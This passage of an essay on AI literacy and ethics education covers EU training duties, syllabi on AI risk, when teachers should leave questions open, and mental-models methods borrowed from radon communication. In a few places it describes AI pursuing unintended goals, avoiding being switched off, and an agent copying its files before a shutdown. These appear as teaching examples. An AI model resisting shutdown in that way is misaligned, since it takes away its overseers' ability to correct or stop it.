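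The sample also leans towards people who are comfortable with AI. Ithaka S+R invited 28,200 instructors and stopped at 500 responses, and several instructors replied that they objected to AI and wouldn't take part. One who did take part wrote that knowing how "to disable and resist AI is the most important skill". The instructor probably had in mind students who let a chatbot do their homework, but whether people can switch off an AI system is also the central question about loss of control.

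### The duty on employers in Europe

Many professionals finished university before any of these courses existed. In the European Union, organisations that provide AI systems or use them in their work now have a legal duty to help their staff learn about AI. From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required them to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, taking into account what their staff already know, how they use the systems and whom the systems affect. They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

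An employer can now meet the duty with suitable training even if some employees learn little from it. The new wording is more realistic than the old, because no employer can guarantee what its employees will understand. It also gives employers less reason to check whether their training works.

Hardly anyone seems to know whether AI literacy training improves people's judgement about AI. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) cites no study in which a workplace programme had this effect. It cites a 2024 review by Lintner, who found that the validated measures of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public, that few had gone through more than basic checks, and that none had been tested across cultures. Interface therefore advises governments not to introduce certificates yet, because certificates without a sound test would only encourage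 box-ticking.

In the meantime, Interface proposes three levels of training. Everyone in an organisation would learn what AI is, which systems the organisation uses, what can go wrong and whom to tell. People who need AI for their jobs would also learn the limits of the systems they use and how to check the output. The highest level is for people who operate or oversee systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. They would learn how to recognise a malfunction and when and how to override the system, and their employer would assess them at least once a year.

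The highest level of training comes closest to teaching professionals about loss of control, but it could miss some of the people who need it. The Act decides what is high-risk largely by a system's purpose. An agent that pays a company's suppliers might not count as high-risk, although it could send a lot of money to the wrong accounts overnight. The accountant who supervises it would get the middle level of training, and might learn to check invoices without practising how to stop a run of payments.

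Her employer could fix this without waiting for a certificate. It could give her a simulated run of 20 payments, with a changed bank account number in the seventh, and see whether she stops the agent before the eighth.

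## Ethics courses: present harms, future catastrophe and how to teach a disputed question

Training that shows an accountant how to stop an AI agent's payments doesn't help her decide whether the company should have given the job to an agent, or what it owes a supplier who went unpaid. Students are most likely to discuss such questions in an ethics course. Goetze (2021), in *Syllabus Showcase*, tells computing students that following the law or a professional code doesn't guarantee they are doing the right thing, so they also need ethical principles and practice in arguing for their convictions.

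### What technology ethics courses cover

*What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2019) analysed 115 syllabi and found that law and policy, and privacy and surveillance, were among the most common topics. The study came out before most people had used a chatbot, but later courses have had similar priorities. Half of Goetze's course deals with specific issues such as intellectual property, privacy and hacking. The *Syllabus* of a data ethics course from fast.ai, which teaches machine learning online, starts with disinformation. Von Eschenbach's *Fundamentals of Technology Ethics and Society Syllabus*, from the University of Notre Dame, lists biased algorithms, privacy, surveillance, social media and the ethics of AI. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) describes a graduate course in Amsterdam where students learn about fairness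 and transparency by trying to reproduce published research.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna would agree with most of these priorities. Present harms also suit a classroom, because students can read a court ruling or talk to someone who lost a benefit.

It is harder to say how many ethics courses include existential risk. Hooper's *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, a syllabus analysis presented in 2026, looks at how courses deal with consequences such as inequality and energy use. A count of those topics doesn't measure how often catastrophe comes up.

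Some ethics courses do cover advanced AI risk. The course topics in *Inside the Data Science Ethics Syllabi* include "AI Safety" and "The Alignment Problem" as well as privacy. But there the alignment problem means the gap between the values built into algorithms and "our human values". This is broader than the narrow sense of alignment, in which a system does what its developers or users intend. Suppose a government wants to save money and buys software that wrongly refuses benefits to poor families. If the government is happy with the refusals, the software is aligned in the narrow sense, but few ethics teachers would say it matches human values. A student who takes both an ethics course and a safety course could use "alignment" in two senses without noticing.

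### Courses built around catastrophe

In fall 2023 a philosophy instructor taught a course on AI risk that combined philosophy, AI safety and the social study of science and technology. The students' subjects ranged from computer science to psychology.

| Weeks | Topics |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | What AI is, how machine learning works, what current models can do |
| 4–7 | The stakes, the risks, superintelligence, cooperation between people and machines |
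| 8–9 | How machines might learn values, and why a capable system could have harmful goals |
| 10–11 | The idea of runaway progress in AI, and whether AI could be conscious |
| 12–13 | The ethics of high-risk technologies, and what we owe to the future |
| 14–15 | Technical work on alignment, and government regulation |

Weeks 8 and 9 cover the parts of the argument missing from the Texas course's readings. One is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal. Another is that some actions, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, help with almost any goal. Students need both ideas to follow Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument and to see where a critic might object.

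People who discussed the draft syllabus online weren't sure which critics to assign. One pointed out that nearly all the required reading came from people with a similar outlook, and wanted students to be able to distinguish what almost everyone accepts, what the instructor firmly believes but a colleague might think crazy, and what is only the instructor's best guess. Another suggested adding articles and tweets by Yann LeCun. Some participants thought LeCun's arguments were poor but agreed that he was influential, so they disagreed about whether to choose critics for the quality of their arguments or for their influence.

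Letting people who expect catastrophe pick their own critics is risky, because they may choose critics who almost agree with them. One participant quoted a complaint that nobody had written a serious, detailed case that the dangers of superintelligence are mostly ordinary. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since published one, which a teacher could now assign.

The instructor also hoped that some students would consider careers in AI safety research. That seems fine in an elective whose students have read the description, as these had, but a required course shouldn't have that goal.

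Law teachers can borrow a unit on the "control problem" from a free casebook on the Open Casebook website. It covers technical reasons for losing control, alignment, and "enfeeblement", the loss of people's ability to manage without machines. One opening question is why safety concerns might be overblown and why they might be underappreciated. But the reading that most directly argues against the danger, Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the Basic AI x-Risk Case*, is only recommended. A note beside it suggests making it required, which would be a clear improvement.

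The group exercise is the best part for a general education teacher to copy. Students list what makes a loss of control more or less likely, who could change each factor, what those people could do, and what might get them to do it. In a later class they share their answers, and each group picks the action it thinks would work best. Students can do this without estimating the probability of extinction. For example, a student might suggest that insurers, who have a reason to act, could refuse to cover agents that nobody can switch off.

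Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) tries to combine the two traditions. It starts with catastrophic risks, then covers safety engineering, the values AI should serve, collective action problems, and governance. The order matters because students may treat a topic that comes late as a side issue, whether it is fairness after several chapters on catastrophe or extinction in the last week of an ethics course.

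### Why the reading lists differ

According to Roytburg and Miller, AI safety researchers tend to blame a system's failures on a badly specified goal, while AI ethics researchers blame the institutions and historical inequalities that the system reproduces. Safety researchers draw on Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the law casebook assigns. Ethics researchers draw on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Teachers mostly assign what they know, and a philosopher trained in one tradition may never have read the other's standard works.

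Each side also has a reason to ignore the other's concerns. Some ethics researchers think talk of extinction distracts from present harms, a claim that experiments can partly test. Some engineers reply that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a system.

Fewer than 10% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller analysed used terms from both fields. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups, so the link depends on a few people. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so many researchers probably know something of each. The study covers co-authorship at computing conferences rather than what philosophy or law teachers assign, so it explains the separate reading lists only indirectly.

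Roytburg and Miller point out that AI ethics and AI safety share some problems, including how people can supervise complex systems. A teacher could build a week around one of these. For example, students could discuss a caseworker who has to approve 600 automated benefit refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds. To say what should change, they would need to consider both the ethics question of who answers to a family that was wrongly refused and the safety question of how anyone can supervise a system that works faster than a person can read.

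### When should a teacher leave a question open?

Students who are assigned both traditions will soon ask which one is right. The philosopher Michael Hand calls teaching "directive" if it aims to persuade students that a claim is true or false, and "nondirective" if it aims only to help them understand the arguments and form their own view. Tillson (2017) explains Hand's "epistemic criterion" for choosing between them in *When to teach for belief*. Under this criterion, teachers should teach a claim as true if we know it is true, and correct students who believe it if we know it is false. They should leave it open if the evidence doesn't settle it but is good enough for reasonable people to take it seriously.

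The rule applies to moral claims as well as factual ones. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand considers "keep your promises" justified and "vote in democratic elections" controversial. He thinks treating a justified standard as controversial misleads students.

Hand gives two main reasons for the criterion. If teachers stay neutral about things the evidence settles, students may learn that evidence doesn't count for much. If teachers try to persuade students of something the evidence doesn't settle, they have to rely on pressure or charm. Hand calls this indoctrination, which he defines as getting people to hold beliefs on a basis other than relevant evidence and argument. In a later paper, *Does indoctrination still matter?* (2025), he argues that indoctrination is a distinctive fault of teaching.

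Tillson finds both reasons weak. Students don't conclude that a maths problem has no answer just because the teacher won't reveal it. And a teacher can, without trickery, give good reasons for a view that other reasonable people reject. He still defends the criterion for "momentous" claims, where a wrong belief could do serious harm. His example is the claim that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. A doctor who knew this and kept quiet because no patient had asked would be morally at fault.

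Many claims about AI risk would be momentous if true, but high stakes don't strengthen the evidence for them. The stakes are a reason to cover the subject, but not to teach the most frightening answer as fact. *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (Tillson, 2023) proposes a separate "momentousness criterion" for deciding what to include.

Other educators would decide differently. If teachers left a question open whenever people disagreed about it, anyone could reopen a settled question by denying the answer loudly enough. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy would treat political questions as open when they are being contested in elections, courts and legislatures. Hess told the education magazine Kappan that whether human behaviour causes climate change is settled, but what to do about it is an open policy question.

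Warnick and Smith propose a more flexible "soft-directive" approach, in which a teacher endorses a position, gives the reasons and asks students to consider why it might be wrong. Sætra (2019) argues in *Teaching Controversial Issues* that the whole debate about criteria rests on false assumptions. Another reply to Hand, *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, warns that teachers will sometimes mistake a controversial matter for a settled one.

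This last warning applies especially to AI. In early 2025 a careful teacher might have taught that language models can't reason logically, as Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West briefly did. Soft-directive teaching suits claims about what AI can currently do, because it gives students an answer and prepares them for a correction. Hand's criterion works better for deciding which parts of the argument about catastrophe a teacher may state as fact.

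### Four claims about AI

| Claim | What we know | How to teach it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems sometimes pursue unintended goals | Researchers have seen it in experiments | As true |
| Test results can mislead | Researchers have seen it in experiments | As true |
| AI will probably cause human extinction this century | Expert estimates of "doom" run from below 0.01% to above 95% | As open |
| Extinction risk isn't worth attention | The answer depends on evidence and on values | As open, one premise at a time |

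Bender and Hanna might object to the word "pursue" in the first claim, since it suggests that the machine wants something. A teacher can avoid that argument by describing the AI that kept going to where the coin used to be, which doesn't require anyone to believe that it wanted anything. Whether such failures will become lethal as systems grow more capable is still an open question, and a teacher who treats the second claim as following from the first is no longer teaching what is known.

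The second claim is just as safe, and the coin example supports it too, provided students don't hear it as "tests are useless".

Reasonable, well-informed people disagree about the third claim. The philosopher Robertson, as summarised on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disputes among experts from disputes between experts and the public. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, though part of the public doesn't. But AI researchers disagree among themselves about extinction, so a teacher can't settle the matter by telling students to trust the experts.

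Some answers to an open question can be more popular than others. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, so a teacher can state as a fact that most respondents thought extinction was unlikely. The teacher shouldn't tell students that it won't happen, because the survey doesn't support that claim.

Someone can reject both the third claim and the fourth, even though they look like opposites. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.01%, the upper end of LeCun's estimate. With about eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 expected deaths, so a low probability alone doesn't show that the risk deserves no attention. A critic also has to argue that the estimate is meaningless, that nobody can do anything useful about the danger, or that the same effort would save more people elsewhere. Bender and Hanna could defend the first or the last, and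 Narayanan and Kapoor could argue for general resilience instead of measures specifically against extinction. These are all serious arguments that remain unsettled.

Teachers can also take sides without meaning to. Tillson describes "micro-directivity", the small signals that show a class what the teacher thinks, such as nodding at one student's comment and raising an eyebrow at another's. In a class on AI, a teacher might smile when somebody mentions extinction or sigh when somebody brings up biased hiring software.

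Hess suggests planning discussions in advance. She also suggests not asking for a show of hands at the start, because people find it hard to change their minds after taking a position in public. She and McAvoy followed 21 high school teachers and found excellent discussions both in classes where the teacher shared their views and in classes where the teacher didn't. They saw no evidence that students aged 17 and 18 adopted a teacher's views. But students from poorer backgrounds were more likely to misunderstand a teacher who shared their own views, and there was some evidence that these students also spoke less.

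### What students bought after an ethics class

Some critics say ethics teaching changes nothing outside the classroom, and others say it indoctrinates, a charge that teachers of nuclear war also faced. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested the first complaint by checking what students bought for lunch. Cokelet and Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, expected a class on the ethics of eating meat to reduce meat purchases. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, because he had found in earlier research that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors.

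The experiment involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. About half the discussion groups read an article against eating meat, talked about it for 50 minutes, and had the option of watching an 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. The other groups did the same with an article and a video on giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

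Schwitzgebel and colleagues then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. They concentrated on purchases of at least $4.99, the price of a cheeseburger, to leave out most snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The fall seemed to last at least several weeks. It came from many students buying meat a little less often, and hardly anyone became a vegetarian.

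Every student also received a $10 voucher for one restaurant, but only a third used it, and just 10% of the users in each group bought a meatless meal. Students' opinions were only weakly related to what they bought. The charity lesson may even have backfired, since students who had discussed charity were less inclined to plan to avoid luxuries than those who had discussed meat.

The design also had weaknesses, because students didn't enter the groups entirely at random, especially in the fall, and vegetarians led all the meat discussions. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) reports a second experiment in which some teaching assistants ate meat and only half the students saw the video. Meat's share of larger purchases fell from 51% to 42% among students who took the classes and stayed constant among those who didn't. The size of the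 drop is uncertain because receipts were available for only 113 of the students taught. The video made no detectable difference to opinions, which also shifted among students whose teaching assistants said they weren't vegetarian.

The effect may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a separate experiment by Jalil and others at Occidental College, where economics students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Their meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, but returned to roughly the old level by the end of the academic year.

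Ethics teaching can change what students do, but we shouldn't expect one class on AI risk to change how they vote. Lunch is an easy case because students choose it almost every day and can see at once how the lesson applies. Elections come every few years, and AI is one issue among many. Teachers would probably have more influence on frequent choices, such as how much access to give an AI agent.

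The experiments don't show that the classes indoctrinated anyone either. Most students in the first meat group still didn't agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, even after reading only one side. Students can also change their behaviour because they heard a good argument, which is what teachers hope for. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of argument from that of emotion and social influence. Hand lists "do not eat meat" among his controversial standards, so by his criterion a teacher shouldn't have been trying to persuade the students.

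The second experiment is also a reason to be cautious about Hess's finding that students don't adopt their teachers' views. Students agreed more with the case against meat if their teaching assistant reported being vegetarian than if the assistant reported eating meat. They were also more likely to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day (31% of students with a vegetarian assistant, compared with 20% of those with a meat-eating one). The assistants' diets weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

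A teacher who assigns only Yudkowsky and Soares, or only Bender and Hanna, may therefore sway the class without intending to. For each of the two open claims about extinction, the course should require a reading by someone who believes the claim and another by someone who rejects it. The two settled claims don't need opposing readings.

A university could test such teaching by offering students an agent that manages their coursework and can, by default, send emails in their name. Half the discussion groups would spend 50 minutes on who could stop an agent that went wrong, and the other half would discuss copyright. With the students' consent, the university would then count how many in each half turned off the permission to send emails. Some students should have a task that requires the agent to send emails, because students who have learned judgement, and not only fear, will leave the permission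 on when they need it.

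## Radon brochures and a method for choosing which concepts to teach

A teacher with 50 minutes to cover AI agents has to leave out nearly everything about them. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman faced the same problem with a brochure. Around 1990, at Carnegie Mellon University, they studied how to inform the public about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. Nobody can see or smell it, so homeowners have to decide whether to pay for a test and, if the level is high, for repairs.

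In interviews, the researchers found that some people thought radon contaminates a house permanently, like toxic waste at an old factory site. The mistake is understandable, since most people have heard that nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. But half of any quantity of radon decays in 3.8 days, and 99.9% is gone after 38 days. The level in a house stays high only because more gas keeps coming in, and a fan that draws air from under the floor can usually keep most of it out.

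Someone who doesn't know that radon problems can be repaired has a sensible reason not to pay for a test. They would think a bad result meant that their house was ruined and that they couldn't honestly sell it. More statistics about lung cancer wouldn't change their mind, but learning that the problem can be fixed might.

### From a map of causes to a brochure

The researchers called their method the mental models approach. A mental model is the set of causes and effects a person uses to explain how something works or goes wrong. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, explains that people often want to know how a risky process works, not only how large the risk is.

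The method starts with a decision, such as whether to test for radon. Experts then draw an influence diagram, a map of the things that affect the outcome. An arrow from one box to another means that knowing the first should change your estimate of the second. In a simple radon diagram, arrows run from the gas in the soil and the cracks in the foundations to the radon level in the house. Other arrows run from that level, and from the hours people spend at home, to lung cancer. Drawing the diagram usually takes several kinds of expert, such as a geologist for the soil and a doctor for the lung cancer.

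Next, researchers interview people from the intended audience. They start with open questions, because asking "Does radon stay in the walls?" can give people the belief the researchers are checking for. *Creating Effective, Evidence-Based Video Communication of Public Health Science (COVCOM Study)*, a plan for research on pandemic advice, recommends interviewing a varied group of about 10 to 15 people. That is enough to find out what people believe but not how common each belief is, so the researchers then give a questionnaire to a larger group.

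Interviews can also expose gaps in the experts' map. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe how farmers in Kenya had rejected a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses. The food safety experts didn't know that shoppers feared the chemical and wouldn't buy the treated meat.

The researchers then write material for the gaps that matter and test it on readers. Choosing the gaps is the hardest part, because interviews and questionnaires typically reveal many more mistakes than a short text can correct. In *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012) advise writers to focus on the facts that would have the greatest effect on the most people. They see little point in filling a common gap if nobody would judge or act differently afterwards.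 Fischhoff describes a study by Merz that applied this idea to surgery on an artery in the neck. Only a few of the many possible side effects made any practical difference to whether a patient should have the operation.

A teacher could use the same rule. The numbers below are invented, for a class of 200.

| Gap in students' knowledge | Students who have it | Share of them who would decide something differently | Students whose decisions change |
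|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know what a token (a piece of text that a model processes) is | 170 | 0% | 0 |
| Think a chatbot copies its answers from a database | 130 | 30% | 39 |
| Think someone can always stop an AI agent in time | 60 | 75% | 45 |

The last mistake is the least common but should come first. Many introductions to AI explain tokens, and students may enjoy learning about them, but in this class the explanation wouldn't change any decisions. In practice, the hard part is filling in the third column. A teacher can estimate its values by asking students to make a decision, explaining the fact, and asking them to decide again.

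### Testing the brochures

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a widely distributed radon brochure. Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *Designing Risk Communications*, wrote two alternatives that contained roughly the same expert facts. Both were better than the EPA's by the researchers' criteria for content, structure and organization. But the researchers had used those criteria to write their own brochures, so that result alone wouldn't persuade a sceptic.

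The companion paper, *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994), compared all three brochures using several measures. Readers said aloud whatever came to mind as they read, which shows a writer where a sentence is confusing. They also solved problems and took a true–false test that let them express how unsure they were.

A good test of radon knowledge needs all of these. A reader might correctly mark "radon decays within days" as true but still advise a neighbour with a high reading to sell the house, because the reader hasn't connected the fact to the decision. The option to express doubt is also useful, because someone who is certain that radon stays in a house for ever needs a different explanation from someone who is guessing.

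*Communicating radon risk effectively* describes a separate, much larger trial that divided 2,300 homeowners into groups to compare six ways of explaining the risk. Four were experimental booklets, which relied on either numbers or words and either gave orders or helped readers judge for themselves. The other two were the EPA's guide and a one-page fact sheet. The researchers checked what people learned, whether their worry matched the radon level in their home, and whether they felt they knew enough to decide about repairs.

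The fact sheet did poorly, but no booklet was best at everything. The one that used words rather than numbers and encouraged readers to use judgement raised quiz scores most, while the two that used numbers better matched people's worry to their actual risk. A university that measured its AI course only with a quiz could therefore pick the wrong version.

None of these measures shows whether anyone tested their home. An Irish trial came closer to measuring that. According to AARST, an association of radon professionals, researchers used behavioural science to redesign letters from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency to householders, then evaluated the new letters in a randomised trial. Earlier trials of this kind had persuaded few people to test. The new letters relied on "nudges" as well as information, so even a large rise in testing wouldn't show that people had better mental models.

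### The deficit model

In *New Report Recommends Research Agenda for Effective Science Communication* (2016), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called the "deficit model" wrong. This is researchers' name for the idea that people would agree with experts if only they had the facts. The report itself, *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), points out that scientific results can be ambiguous or insufficient, and that conclusions change as new findings appear. The radon story can seem to support the deficit model, and Rutkowski (2017), writing for an association of workplace health specialists, admits that the model "makes intuitive sense" and gives communicators the clear job of explaining the facts better.

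People can also agree on the facts and disagree about what to do. Fischhoff describes an early finding that experts and the public sometimes gave similar estimates of how many people a technology kills in an average year, but still disagreed about how risky it was. One possible reason is that the public gave more weight to the chance of a catastrophe. A brochure shouldn't treat that as a mistake to correct, because how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves is a question for public policy, even though its potential size is partly a scientific question.

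The deficit model is popular in arguments about AI. Some people who expect catastrophe think anyone who understood alignment would want a halt, and some people in the industry think anyone who understood AI would stop worrying. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Arvind Narayanan both know a great deal about AI, yet they disagree about whether it is likely to kill everyone.

Fischhoff also warns against comparing a new risk with one that people already accept, because communicators often choose such comparisons to win an argument. If an instructor said that AI is no more dangerous than driving, students could reply that they accept the risk of driving because it gets them to work.

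The mental models method rests on a narrower claim than the deficit model does, and one that researchers can test. The claim is that a particular mistake leads some people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise make, and that correcting it will help them. They may still disagree with the experts, since a homeowner who understands radon perfectly may choose to spend money on a new roof instead of on reducing radon.

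The method assumes that people lack some facts, so it keeps the sensible part of the deficit model. It may achieve little where a belief is part of someone's political identity. In *The Limits of Science Communication?* (Issues in Science and Technology), a reader from Harvard asks what Kara Morgan and Fischhoff would recommend for people who deny climate change. Explaining the greenhouse effect might not persuade such a person, but explaining flood risk could still help them decide whether to buy insurance. If AI risk becomes a partisan issue, teachers may likewise do more to inform students' decisions at work than their votes.

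### What people think a chatbot does

In a survey of Americans discussed by Mishra (2026) in *How do people think AI works?*, 45% said a chatbot answers a question by looking up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the intended answer, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, which is close to the 25% expected from picking one of the four options at random. Regular users did no better, at 27%, so using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach people how it works. Older people also tended to believe that programmers had written the rules.

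The survey probably exaggerates how wrong people are. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so someone who chose "database" may have been thinking of that. The intended answer is also incomplete, because developers later train their models with rewards. Someone who has learned only that AI "guesses the next word" may not expect it to find a flaw in a bank's software.

Even computing students make some of these mistakes. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, surveyed 63 computer engineering students in their last years at a university in Abu Dhabi. Fifty-two tried to explain why chatbots make things up. Most blamed how the systems generate text, but some thought the chatbot had failed to find the answer in its database, or that the algorithm had a bug. Others blamed unclear prompts. One gave the wrong but probably harmless explanation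 that chatbots start making things up "when tokens get very large".

The database mistake matters more because it could affect how people check an answer. When the students described how they spotted errors, 46% of their comments mentioned verification. Of those, 30% involved going back to the same chatbot, for example to ask how confident it was. Going back would make sense if the chatbot could look up the record again. Different answers to the same question suggest a guess, but two identical answers can both be wrong. Shoufan and Esmaeil didn't test whether the students who believed the chatbot used a database were the ones who relied on it to check itself.

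People may not notice that they have misunderstood. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) describes a study of 17 people who used AI to make images. Ten had said they understood the inner workings of such tools, but misconceptions were widespread in the participants' explanations. One participant took the blame for a poor picture, saying the AI had "tried its best" with the instructions. A user who thinks this way will keep rewriting the prompt and may never ask whether the tool is unsuitable.

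Beginners may also think a malfunctioning machine has a will of its own. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react to nonsensical chatbot replies. People with a background in computing or long experience of chatbots treated the replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought the machine was acting by itself, found the replies uncanny and became more afraid of AI in general.

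These novices may also say that a machine has to be conscious to be dangerous, but the research doesn't show that they would. Films may have less influence than teachers assume. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what technology AI first brought to mind, the most common answer was chatbots, and only about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction.

Most of this research is about systems that answer questions, but concern about loss of control is mainly about agents. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the plan for a research workshop, explains that people's beliefs about agents are harder to study because agents are opaque, keep adapting, and act on people's behalf across files, applications and the web. A person's explanation of an agent may become outdated while the researcher is still conducting interviews.

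### Ten concepts to try out

The table lists ten concepts a general education course could teach. "Evidence" means researchers have found people who hold the misconception. "Inference" means the misconception is plausible, but the studies above didn't measure it.

| Concept | Misconception | Decision it affects | Test question | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Programmers write each rule or reply | Whether to believe a company that says it has fixed a fault | A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Could an engineer delete the line responsible? | Evidence |
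| Fluent errors | A chatbot copies its answers from a database | When to check an answer elsewhere | The chatbot says it is 95% sure. What have you learned? | Evidence |
| Unintended goals | Every failure comes from a bug or a bad prompt | Whether to give an agent a target | A firm rewards its agent for short phone calls. How could it score well and help nobody? | Evidence for chatbot errors, inference for agents |
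| Harm without a mind | Only a conscious machine could act against people | Whether to support rules on shutting systems down | An agent copies its files before a shutdown. Does it have to be afraid? | Inference |
| Limits of testing | A system that passed its tests is safe | Whether to buy or approve it | An agent made no serious mistake in 1,000 trials. Is it ready for a million jobs? | Inference |
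| Misuse | AI is dangerous only when it makes mistakes | Whether to restrict access to the most capable models | How could a model that works perfectly help a thief? | Inference |
| Competitive pressure | A careful company can always wait | Whether to back rules that bind every company | Two firms want another month of testing, but the first to launch wins the customers. What will they do? | Inference |
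| Human oversight | Anyone who signs off on a decision has checked it | How many decisions one person should approve | A nurse approves 300 AI suggestions in a shift. What would you ask her manager? | Evidence that people check badly, inference about what they believe |
| Harm at scale | A rare error does little damage | Whether a government should use one system everywhere | A system wrongly refuses one in 200 of four million claims. How many people is that? | Inference |
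| Expert disagreement | If experts disagree, any guess is as good as another | How to vote before the evidence is in | One expert says 1% and another says 20%. Which precaution might both support? | Fischhoff's observation about climate change, inference for AI |

A student who has only memorised a phrase will find most of these questions hard. Knowing that "tests can't prove safety", for instance, isn't enough to work out how much risk 1,000 clean trials rule out. If the agent made a serious mistake in 0.3% of jobs, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 1,000 trials without one (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trials therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 0.3%, or almost 3,000 serious mistakes in a million jobs. This is optimistic, because it assumes that the jobs resemble the trials.

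Answering the question about refused claims takes only division, but an error rate that a sales brochure could describe as 99.5% accuracy still affects 20,000 people. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna would probably put that row first.

Five of the ten rows rest entirely on inference, including misuse and harm without a mind, which are central to advanced AI risk. A teacher should therefore check the table before copying it into a syllabus. Before term, the teacher could interview a dozen students from different subjects, starting with "How might AI cause serious harm?" and saying as little as possible. If all twelve bring up criminals, the teacher doesn't need to spend class time explaining that misuse exists. Their answers might also reveal an eleventh misconception that no expert would have thought of, as the radon interviews did.

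Correcting the two best-documented misconceptions might change students' behavior very little. A student can learn that a chatbot has no database and still accept whatever it writes about tax. A teacher could test this by giving students an AI answer containing a false tax rule before and after the lesson, and counting how many look up the rule.

### When the experts don't share a map

Experts agreed on how radon gets into a house and how to remove it. Experts on AI have no comparable agreement. If the method needs an expert map and experts would draw different ones, a teacher who picks one could be presenting one camp's opinion as the correct mental model.

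This objection is serious, but drawing an influence diagram requires less agreement than making a forecast. Radon experts argued about how many cancers low levels of the gas cause, but they could still draw an arrow from radon to cancer. Narayanan and Yudkowsky could both accept an arrow from an agent's permissions to the damage it can do, and another from commercial competition to the time a company spends on testing. They would disagree about whether more capable systems will be able to resist correction, and whether people would have time to respond. A teacher can draw the arrows both accept as solid lines and the disputed ones as dotted lines, with a name beside each.

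Researchers have used mental models before the science was settled. *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information* notes that health authorities had to advise the public during the COVID-19 pandemic without a scientific consensus, and suggests that mental models can help in such conditions. Evidence about the virus arrived within months and settled many of the arguments, but evidence about whether people could lose control of a highly capable AI system may come slowly, or too late to be useful.

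Fischhoff noticed in the 1990s that people sometimes treated the debate over global warming as though "anything goes", although the estimates of the most and least worried scientists overlapped considerably. Students could easily make the same mistake about AI, where experts disagree more widely. Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun are at opposite extremes on the chance of "doom", but a student would be wrong to conclude that experts know nothing, since both men could agree that an agent with access to a bank account can empty it.

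Bender and Hanna pose a harder problem because they would object to the map's endpoint. If the last box is "loss of control", lost benefits and stolen work appear only as steps toward it, or not at all. Dotted lines can't fix that, so the teacher needs a second map that ends with people harmed by automated decisions. Human oversight and competitive pressure belong on both maps, which is a good reason to teach them early. The teacher should still keep a concept that appears on only one map, such as the idea that AI can cause harm without having a mind, because the camp that drew that map may be right.

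How much the dotted lines matter depends on the decision. A hospital pharmacist needs only the solid lines to decide whether to let AI change prescriptions overnight. A voter considering an international halt also needs to see which dotted lines the case for a halt depends on.

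## Lessons on nuclear war and climate change: fear, distance and the ability to act

A student can understand how AI might cause a catastrophe and still avoid the subject, because it is frightening and nothing one person does seems to help. American teachers had this problem with nuclear war in the early 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. One teaching unit from the time, the National Education Association's *Choices* (1983), had ten lessons for junior high school pupils, aged about 12 to 14. The association, the country's largest teachers' union, produced it with its Massachusetts branch and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against the arms race.

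### What pupils did in "Choices"

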